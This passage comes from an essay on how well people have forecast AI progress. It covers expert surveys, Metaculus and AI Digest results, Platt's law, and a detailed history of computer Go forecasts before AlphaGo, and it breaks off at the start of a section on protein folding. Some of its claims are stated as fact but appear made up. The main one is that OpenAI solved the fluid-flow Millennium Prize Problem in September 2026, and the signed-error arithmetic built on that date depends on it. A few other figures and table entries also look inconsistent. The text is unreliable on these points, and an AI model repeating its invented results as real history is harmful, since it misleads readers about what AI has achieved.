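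By March, Cotra guessed that AI would be able to do tasks of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks earlier, she had thought even half that length unlikely. She works at METR and had followed AI forecasting for years, so inattention is unlikely to explain her earlier view. Her change of mind is still weaker evidence than a graded forecast, and her new guess may never be graded, because she doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the best models by December.

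### Mathematics

Forecasters have been most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median date for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The signed error is 2026 − 2054 = −28 years.

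The survey's details could make the error somewhat larger or smaller. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told researchers to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). By that standard, solving a Millennium problem may have been feasible in 2025, which would make the error in the 2054 forecast slightly larger.

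However, forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which they gave a 50% chance put machines that could do every task better than humans 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away, and the combined figure was 24 years. If the Millennium forecast shrank in the same proportion, from 24 to 17, its median would move from 2054 to about 2045, which would still be wrong by almost two decades.

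The LEAP panel did better, though it had an easier question and answered later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the experts' median probabilities that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On these numbers, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2030s, so the panel was about eleven years too slow. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel on other questions, gave only 7% by the end of 2027. A 10% chance coming true isn't remarkable on its own, but it is harder to dismiss when the same people also underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

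In 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about fluid flow, although forecasters had had a sensible reason to think that research would take much longer than contests. After the Olympiad result in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a different Millennium problem about prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no date and allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon disappear.

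Todd had made the same assumption, expecting a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The expert medians imply a gap of 24 years, with Olympiad gold in 2030 and a Millennium problem in 2054. That figure is only a rough guide because the dates come from different people in different years, but the actual gap was fourteen months. Todd could name few people who had predicted this. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

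### One surprise or several

These forecasts all covered the same few years, and nearly all of the early outcomes came from large language models. Perhaps a single surprise, that language models can learn to reason, made the forecasts about MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and programming wrong. Critics of the view that outcomes now run early can say that its evidence is one event counted many times.

They are partly right. Minerva alone explains both the worst result in Steinhardt's first year and the superforecasters' poor first guess in the tournament, and forecasts that share a cause provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The once-in-a-thousand figure for the tournament is also far too small, because it treats four related questions as independent.

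But later forecasters knew about surprises that earlier ones hadn't seen, and they still expected too little progress. If there had been only one surprise, people who made forecasts after it should have stopped being wrong in the same direction. The tournament's final forecasts came after Minerva. ChatGPT had been out for two years when researchers gave 2054 for a Millennium problem. Todd joined LEAP the month after the Olympiad result, and Cotra made her forecast when the faster trend was already visible.

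A better explanation may be that forecasters accept each surprise but assume that progress will then return to its old pace. Todd says he did this when he chose numbers between the two trends, and that his forecasts became more accurate once he started relying on the faster one. This would also explain why Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts and the survey after o3 succeeded, since both were made just after a surprise and looked only a year ahead, which left little time for another.

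If this is right, forecasters should also keep moving their dates earlier. Someone who has already taken all the evidence into account should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. The dates for individual milestones support the early view less. Most of them moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but of the 18 that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Many researchers in 2016 seem to have expected faster progress over the next few years than there was.

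There is good evidence that most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities since 2021, and that they kept doing so after the first surprise. The evidence that this tendency is permanent is much weaker, because there have been perhaps three or four separate surprises in five years, all while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on the same kind of system. If spending growth slows, forecasters who have learned to expect fast progress could start to overestimate AI's abilities.

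Some open forecasts will test this. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert thought AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If the length of software tasks AI can do keeps doubling at the 2019–2025 rate Cotra describes, AI will reach that success rate in early 2027. The panel's forecasts for general AI will take longer to check. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI can outdo nearly all professionals at desk work, at a reasonable cost. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median forecast for when is 2050.

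## The case that the errors have no fixed direction

Someone can accept that forecasters have underestimated AI since 2021 and still doubt that their errors have a lasting direction. On this third view, an expert's date for a milestone is an informed guess, and the size and direction of its error depend on things the expert couldn't know, such as which research approach would suddenly succeed and which problems the big laboratories would lose interest in. Most milestones will arrive earlier than forecast in some decades and later in others. The forecasts can be very inaccurate, but nobody could reliably have improved them by moving all the dates in the same direction.

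### The 2016 survey

The main evidence comes from the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The invitation didn't mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI wouldn't be more likely to respond. Each respondent saw only some of the 32 milestones, so a milestone could have as few as 24 respondents.

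Levermore (2023) lists the median number of years respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. For playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, the figures were 1, 3 and 5.5 years. For proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, they were 10, 50 and 90 years.

When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, he compared the median year for each milestone with the year he thought AI had first reached it. AI had reached six milestones four or five years early, and had not reached another six by their median year.

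| Early (median year, year reached) | Late (median year) |
|---|---|
| Writing simple Python code (2026, 2021) | Beating the best StarCraft players (2020) |
| Showing a filmed scene from a new angle (2026, 2021) | Beating the best Angry Birds players (2020) |
| Transcribing speech (2026, 2022) | Beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (2021) |
| Answering open-ended factual questions (2026, 2022) | Folding laundry (2021.5) |
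| Answering questions with no settled answer (2026, 2022) | Telephone banking (2022) |
| Explaining an AI's moves in a game (2026, 2022) | Translating as well as a fluent amateur (2023) |

Of the other twenty, five came within about a year of their median date and fifteen weren't due yet. In a separate grading of the survey, Levermore estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied about nine milestones would be reached by February 2023, and he counted ten that had been. He also found that moving all the dates earlier or later would have made them less accurate.

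Although the early and late milestones are equal in number, five of the six early ones involve language or code, and four of the six late ones involve games or robots. Levermore saw the same split. It isn't perfect, since the other two late milestones, telephone banking and translation, are language tasks. Some of the games may also be late only because nobody was trying. The survey asked what would be feasible, but a grader can usually count only what someone has done in public.

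The early milestones also all had a median year of 2026, while the late ones were all due by 2023. This is partly because Alexander was grading in 2023, when a milestone due in 2026 could already be early but could not yet be late. Of the eleven milestones due by 2023, six were late, five came within about a year of their dates, and none came early. Noise alone could produce some of this apparent bias towards lateness, because the soonest dates on a list tend to be ones that were too soon by chance.

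### The same questions in 2022

The organisers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they sent it to about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. Of these, 738 replied, and only about 45 of those respondents had taken part in 2016.

This time Alexander counted nine early milestones and no late ones, since none was due yet. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. The true count may be eleven, because Alexander lists speech transcription and the filmed scene as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but not when he grades the 2022 one.

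Three of the nine had happened before the survey opened. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code and to group unfamiliar objects in 2025, although it had done both in 2021. The organisers had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that the questions referred to harder tasks than the ones already solved. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached within four months of the survey's close, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

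They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again put Angry Birds first, but AI still hadn't beaten the game's best players when Alexander wrote.

AI researchers are unlikely to have become that much worse at forecasting in six years. They may never have been good at it, and their 2016 forecasts may have matched the progress that followed by chance.

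### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt observed that people predict human-level AI will arrive about thirty years after they make the prediction. Alexander suggests thirty years is an attractive answer because nobody will ask which current research leads there, people alive today will still be interested, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check.

*Bio Anchors*, an essay on Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, lists several forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2023, both 22 years ahead. In a 1993 speech, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted 2023, 30 years ahead, but he knew about the law and may have been joking. Cotra predicted 2052, 32 years ahead.

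The two surveys test Platt's law better than a few famous predictions can, because they used the same questions six years apart. Respondents with settled beliefs and no new information would have named the same years both times. Under Platt's law, every date would have been six years later in the second survey. Alexander found a median change of three years, halfway between no change and the six years that Platt's law predicts.

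Even a partial habit of this kind could explain why one survey did well and the other badly. Suppose experts say that any moderately hard problem is about six years away, and AI solves one of these problems in 2023. Experts who answered in 2016 said 2022, and they look prescient. Experts who answered in 2022 said 2028, and they look foolish. In general, if someone in year *t* always adds *h* years, and the milestone arrives in year *T*, then

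signed error = *T* − (*t* + *h*)

The error is +1 for the first group and −5 for the second. A milestone arrives later than forecast if the forecast was made more than *h* years before it happened, and earlier if the forecast was made less than *h* years before. Neither group misjudged how hard the problem is, because their forecasts didn't depend on its difficulty.

The same habit could produce forecasts that are too early for decades and then too late. If people always say human-level AI is thirty years away and it arrives in 2030, a forecast made in 1960 will have been forty years too early, and one made in 2020 will have been twenty years too late. A critic in 2000 would have found that every forecast that had come due was too early, and concluded that forecasters were biased towards early dates.

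Under Platt's law, the forecast date for human-level AI should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the survey date hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result for 49 of the 2016 respondents, who were surveyed again after three years. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

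The milestones also fit the law only partly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates for three of the most distant ones moved much earlier: top-journal theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 milestones moved an average of one year earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year of ChatGPT's release and the public excitement that followed, whereas under the law they would have moved about a year later. Respondents do react to evidence, at least when it is obvious.

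The effect of wording is better evidence that many respondents were guessing. In 2016, those asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people said 45 years, while those asked about every *occupation* said 122 years. Two random groups of researchers with worked-out views would be unlikely to differ by 77 years on nearly the same question.

### Metaculus

Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, so they have more reason than survey respondents to think hard about their forecasts. Before ChatGPT, their errors on AI also went in both directions. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 16 questions that asked for a quantity, such as how many computers would reach a certain speed. Progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight of them and slower on the other eight.

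The crowd's errors showed almost no bias towards early or late outcomes, but it was far too confident. About eight of the 16 results should have fallen within the middle half of its forecasts, and only two did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly by luck about once in 500 tries. Some of the causes had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips, which ruined one forecast, and some records stood because nobody had tried to beat them.

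Dillon's yes-or-no questions are weak evidence that AI developments tend to arrive later than forecast. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If those probabilities were right and the developments were independent, a shortfall that large would have a probability of about 2.5%. But AI developments often happen together, so the real probability is higher. Half of the questions covered 77 days or less, which makes them a poor guide to forecasts of distant milestones.

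Forecasts that err in both directions can still be informative. Metaculus analysed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 for the crowd and 0.182 for a forecast that gives more weight to users with better records. Both beat the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasters who were nearly right about FrontierMath in 2025 were answering a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. The survey had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

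| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
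| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure of. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained the result.

Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, and Binksmith and his co-authors later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to the correct record, the forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large. OSWorld's scores are hard to compare over time, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks.

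The revenue forecast was much worse, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. Here too the survey gave an outdated starting point, from August 2024. But even if respondents had started from the companies' actual rate that December, about $6.4 billion, the growth they expected would have given a forecast of only about $22 billion, which was still too low. They overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

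Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Even Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, overestimated some of the progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their least accurate forecasts were for RE-Bench, where both expected higher scores than AI achieved.

People who think AI outcomes tend to come earlier than forecast can reasonably reply that this survey's respondents expected unusually fast progress. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter, and half expected human-level AI by 2030, while the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. If this group was about right, most other people expected too little progress.

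### Errors that cancel out

Both of the other camps can also argue that forecasts may look unbiased overall because two opposite biases cancel out. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. In 2023 it published an analysis of the 69 that had clear answers by then. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. The difference between these groups was unlikely to be due to chance.

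The analysis gives proponents of the late view only weak grounds to argue that AI's wider effects lag behind its test scores. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are stronger evidence for the early view, because they are closer to what people mean by AI progress.

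The AI Digest survey contains a similar case. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but it combined forecasts from before and after o3. The earlier group's median was about 30 points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high.

Defenders of the third view can answer that anyone can find groups with opposite errors once the results are in. The 2016 survey, for example, could have suggested that coding milestones arrive earlier than forecast and game milestones later, but the one benchmark on which AI fell short of the AI Digest forecast was a coding test, SWE-bench Verified. Knowing about a bias in some category helps a forecaster only if the bias lasts. The strongest evidence of a lasting bias is for the tendency to underestimate benchmark scores, which also appeared in Steinhardt's contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Todd's comparison of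 recent forecasts.

### Acceleration

The third view has more difficulty with a period in which progress keeps speeding up. Suppose a problem needs 60 units of progress and the field makes 10 a year. A forecaster who assumes a steady pace will predict a solution in six years. If the pace grows by 10% a year, the solution takes just under five years, and if it falls by 10% a year, it takes almost nine. The forecaster isn't biased if nobody can tell which will happen. But a forecaster who sees the pace rising and still assumes it will stay constant will predict too late a date every time. Platt's law has the same weakness, because it puts the solution a fixed number of years away regardless of the pace.

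Most researchers surveyed thought progress was speeding up. In the 2016 survey, 67% said it had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% said the reverse. In 2022 the figures were 56% and 18%. People may remember recent advances better than old ones, so these answers don't prove an acceleration. Despite their belief in one, the respondents' forecast date for human-level AI moved by just a year between the two surveys.

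Allowing for acceleration is hard even for people who try. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up in her 2026 forecast for software tasks, but within weeks she thought the forecast was much too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that she decided in the middle of the year that this forecast had failed too, though the case was less clear on a closer look.

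Defenders of the third view can reply that no acceleration lasts forever, and that milestones will arrive later than forecast once this one ends. That may well be right over the next fifty years, but it gives little help with forecasts for the next two.

In 2023 Alexander argued against correcting expert forecasts for bias. He wrote that each side assumes the other is biased, while many of the experts have already tried to allow for their own biases. A reader who adjusts the experts' dates by instinct will probably make them worse, so he accepted a range of 10 to 40 years for AI that can do anything people can. This is a good argument against adjusting by instinct, but a weaker one against corrections based on a series of graded forecasts, of which there were few in 2023. Someone who followed his advice in December 2024 would have accepted 2054 as the date for solving a problem like the Millennium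 Prize Problems. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now judges Cotra's 2020 date for human-level AI to have been about twenty years too late, although no outcome has yet settled the question.

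## Was computer Go early in 2016?

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is probably the most cited example of AI arriving early. In January that year, Silver and Hassabis (2016) introduced DeepMind's program in *AlphaGo* and wrote that experts had thought a computer was at least ten years away from beating an elite professional, but they didn't name the experts. People had been forecasting this milestone for decades, however, and their dates ranged from before 2016 to almost the end of the century.

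### Why Go was hard

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The method that worked for chess was to list the possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, and then score the position at the end of each sequence. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives two reasons why this method fails in Go. The first is that Go has too many possible moves. A chess player has roughly 40 to choose from, but a Go player can have more than 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

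Scoring positions is an even bigger problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate of who is ahead. A Go stone's value depends mostly on how it works with the stones around it and whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may not be clear until much later in the game.

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method that avoided the scoring problem, and a French team was working on something similar. Their approach is now called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random legal moves for both sides from the current position until the game ends, and records who won. It repeats this many thousands of times. If the side to move wins 73% of the games that start with one move and 54% of those that start with another, the first move is probably better. The program simulates more games for the moves that are doing well, but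 keeps trying some of the others in case their early results were unlucky.

This method also let Go programs benefit more from faster computers, because a program that judges moves by simulating games can use extra processing power to simulate more of them. Between about 2000 and 2006, extra power had done little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

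AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. The policy network estimated which moves a strong player would make, so the search could ignore most of the 250 options. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from human experts' games until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%, and then improved it through self-play. The value network learned from games of self-play to estimate who would win from a given position, which supplied the score that Go programs had lacked.

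In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, but Fan was only among the top 600 to 700 players in the world, according to Cauwet and Teytaud's *Human vs Machine*. AlphaGo then beat Lee four games to one in March 2016, and won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* treats the match against Ke as the point when AI passed the best humans. The signed errors below use 2016, because most people who say Go came early mean the match against Lee. Using 2017 would add one year to each error.

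### Forecasts before 2000

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which ran an annual tournament for Go programs, offered 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than US$1 million) to a program that could beat a human in four out of seven games without a handicap. The opponent had to be a top professional according to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, but a newly qualified professional according to computer-go.info's *1998 ING Cup* (1998). The prize expired unclaimed in 2000 (Taipei Times, 2006).

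No program came close. The foundation also gave smaller prizes for beating young Taiwanese trainees with a handicap, which let the program place several stones before its opponent placed any. The best result was in 1997, when a program called HandTalk won two of three games with an 11-stone handicap. In 2000, the trainees won all three games against that year's best program, which had a nine-stone handicap.

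AlphaGo came 16 years after the prize's deadline, but a prize deadline is a poor substitute for a forecast. The foundation may have hoped that someone would win, or it may have felt safe offering so much money because it expected nobody would.

The best-known forecast in the other direction dates from July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. That would be 2097, so AlphaGo was 81 years early. Hut was not a computer-Go researcher, and it is unclear from his hedged wording whether a century was his median estimate.

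A less famous forecast from the following month was much closer. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Their median must have been somewhat earlier than 2020, so AlphaGo was less than four years ahead of it and may have been late.

David Levy's forecast is harder to dismiss than Hut's, because Levy had spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs and had forecast chess very well. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. But in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* he admitted that he had been telling people since 1994 that Go would take until about 2035. He reasoned that strong Go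 players often can't explain why a move is good, so programmers would have no knowledge to put into their programs. AlphaGo didn't need the explanations because it learned from the moves.

Some forecasts from the same period were about an easier milestone. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought their answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him before 2011. Tromp won the bet in December 2010 by beating a program called Many Faces of Go four games to none. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that in January 2012 he lost to another program, Zen, by three games to one. Zen was probably already the stronger program in 2010, but its author had not entered it, so Tromp may have won the bet only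 because he did not face Zen.

### Forecasts after 2006

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the main designers of Deep Blue, wrote in October 2007 that he believed someone could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee about a year and a half before the ten years were up.

Hsu was nearly right about the date but wrong about the method. He wanted to search huge numbers of positions, as Deep Blue had done. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* summarises his main argument, that chips were improving fast enough for engineers to build a dedicated Go machine with a million times Deep Blue's power by about 2017. He suspected that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part in beating the best players on the full board. Go programmers argued about this in a mailing-list thread started by Shriver (2007), *Former Deep Blue Research working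 on Go*, where one thought the remark damaged Hsu's credibility and another thought it accurate. AlphaGo did use Monte Carlo search, so Hsu was partly lucky to get the date nearly right.

Rémi Coulom's forecast makes AlphaGo look most surprising. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, which had beaten a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2014. A *Wired* article quoted him as saying that a win without a handicap was "maybe ten years" away. The article appeared on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Ten years from then is 2024, so AlphaGo was eight years early.

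Other specialists were more hopeful. In July 2014 Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but gave no date. Schaeffer had come to think it plausible that a computer would beat the top players soon, according to a note in the online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. Ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime.

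Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed in 2016 that experts had agreed computer Go would take another decade. He knew of no careful survey of their opinions. About a year before AlphaGo's match with Fan became public, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also pointed to Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya. In 2011, Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and calculated that programs would pass the best humans in four years.

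| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Signed error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2000 | Ing Foundation's prize | None, only a deadline | 2000 | +16 |
| 1994 onwards | David Levy | About 2035 | 2035 | −19 |
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps 100 years or more | 2097 | −81 |
| August 1997 | Foresight Exchange | 60% chance before 2020 | Before 2020 | Above −4 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Within 10 years | 2017 | −1 |
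| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 4 years | 2015 | +1 |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe 10 years | 2024 | −8 |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | "Eventually" | None | None |
| About early 2015 | Michael Bowling | 5 years at most | 2020 | −4 |

Most of the errors are negative, but several of the forecast dates are not medians. Hsu and Bowling gave the latest date they expected, so their medians were presumably earlier and their errors closer to zero.

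Hsu and Coulom both said ten years, but Coulom made his forecast seven years after Hsu, so his error was seven years larger, as Platt's law would predict. Two forecasts are too few to show that either man was following a habit. Hsu's smaller error doesn't show that he understood Go programs better than Coulom, who had helped to develop the method that Hsu dismissed.

### The trend before AlphaGo

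Go handicaps make it possible to check the milestone against measured progress as well as opinions. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared several records of program strength and found that programs had improved by about one stone a year, meaning that a program typically needed one fewer handicap stone each year against the same opponent.

Computer-go.info lists public games between programs and people, so we can work out what someone extending this trend would have predicted at different times. The site's owner, Nick Wedd, treats the Taiwanese trainees as three stones weaker than the top professionals, and counts a handicap of *n* stones as *n* − ½ stones. HandTalk's 1997 win with 11 stones therefore put it 10½ stones behind the trainees and 13½ behind the top professionals.

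| Result | Stones to make up | Even game expected | Signed error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997: HandTalk beats trainees with 11 stones | 13½ | Mid-2011 | About +5 |
| March 2012: Zen beats Masaki Takemiya with 4 stones | 3½ | Late 2015 | About +½ |
| March 2015: DolBaram beats Cho Chikun with 4 stones | 3½ | Late 2018 | About −2½ |

The same rule makes AlphaGo late, on time or early depending on when one applies it. These figures are rough, since a single win doesn't measure a program's strength precisely. Takemiya and Cho were also past their best, so the gap to Lee was probably larger than 3½ stones and AlphaGo somewhat earlier than the last two rows suggest. But the gap would have to be five or six stones larger than 3½ to make AlphaGo eight years early.

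The table also shows why Coulom was cautious. Programs had improved quickly after 2006. In August 2008 MoGo needed nine stones to beat an 8-dan professional, and less than four years later Zen needed only four against Takemiya, a 9-dan. Over the next three years the best programs still needed four. Schaeffer and his co-authors also noted that progress had slowed. Ten years would have been a reasonable guess for someone who expected the slower pace to continue.

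The slowdown was ending before AlphaGo. Some Go programs had used neural networks since the 1990s, but in late 2014 programmers turned to deep convolutional networks, also used to recognise images, and these proved very effective. Brundage noted that a program from Facebook had gained two or three dan ranks in a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen had reached a new high on a popular Go server in January 2016. He concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in published results, but not necessarily ahead of a trend that allowed for how much more DeepMind had put into the problem.

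### Hardware and spending

AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs when it played Fan. At one event in November 2014, Go programs had run on dual-core laptops. If AlphaGo won mainly because Google could afford more computers, then Coulom may have been right about the pace of research and wrong only about how much a company would spend.

Go programmers measure the effect of hardware in Elo points, a measure of playing strength in which a 400-point lead makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 points, and less with each further doubling. A program would therefore beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. Constantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) found a similar pattern in DeepMind's results, where each multiplication of the hardware added only a roughly constant number of points. A hundred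 times as much hardware is between six and seven doublings, so it might add about 600 points.

Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 on the least hardware DeepMind tested to well over 3,000 on the most, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. He also thought it was unclear how far ahead of earlier programs AlphaGo was on equal hardware, because nobody had run a proper comparison.

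There is good evidence that the new method mattered too. Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, lost only one of 500 games against other leading programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves, about the head start that programs of the time needed against top professionals. Results between programs don't translate exactly into results against people, but these suggest that AlphaGo had closed much of the gap with top professionals before DeepMind added the other machines.

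Earlier Go programs had also run on large computers, without comparable success. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap. Later in 2016, Zen ran on two ordinary processors and four graphics processors and won one of three even games against Cho Chikun. Zen's developers had a corporate sponsor by then and could read DeepMind's paper, but they needed far less hardware than DeepMind had used.

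DeepMind also had more people, with 15 to 20 working on AlphaGo, while individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs. Levy blamed his error on failing to foresee that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would decide to work on Go. According to the game-AI developer Alex Champandard, experts at a meeting about a year before the announcement had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

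The forecasters couldn't have known that DeepMind would choose Go, but a forecast of when a milestone will arrive covers anyone who might reach it, including a company that has not started yet. If forecasters regularly leave out the chance that someone will suddenly spend much more, their dates will be too late on average, which is a bias rather than bad luck. Go alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

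### How much one milestone can show

Computer Go is a counterexample to the literal version of Hofstadter's law. Levy and Coulom knew the field, their forecasts were about beating the best human players, and AlphaGo did that years before the dates they gave. Researchers later found weaknesses in stronger Go programs, but neither forecast required a program without weaknesses.

The forecasts in the first table all share one outcome, so Go counts only once in testing whether AI milestones come early on average, however many forecasts someone collects about it. If DeepMind had chosen a different problem and another team had beaten the best players in 2020, every signed error would be four years higher. Hsu's would be +3, and people might now cite Go as another case of AI arriving late, although Coulom's would still be −4.

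## Was protein structure prediction early in 2020?

In about 2016, DeepMind began building AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In November 2020, its second version did so well in the field's main contest that the organisers declared a fifty-year-old problem solved for single proteins. People often say that this came decades early. The usual evidence is what scientists said after they had seen the result, whereas Levy and Coulom forecast dates for Go before AlphaGo beat Lee.

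### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) traces the prediction problem to Christian Anfinsen, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for finding that an unfolded protein folds back into its original shape. The order of the amino acids must therefore largely determine the shape, so someone who knows the order should in principle be able to predict the shape without measuring it.

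Measuring a protein's shape can take years of laboratory work. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its result, biologists knew the sequences of 180 million proteins by then but the shapes of only about 170,000. Computers can't find a shape by checking every possibility either. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take 10^300 different shapes.

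### The contest and its scores

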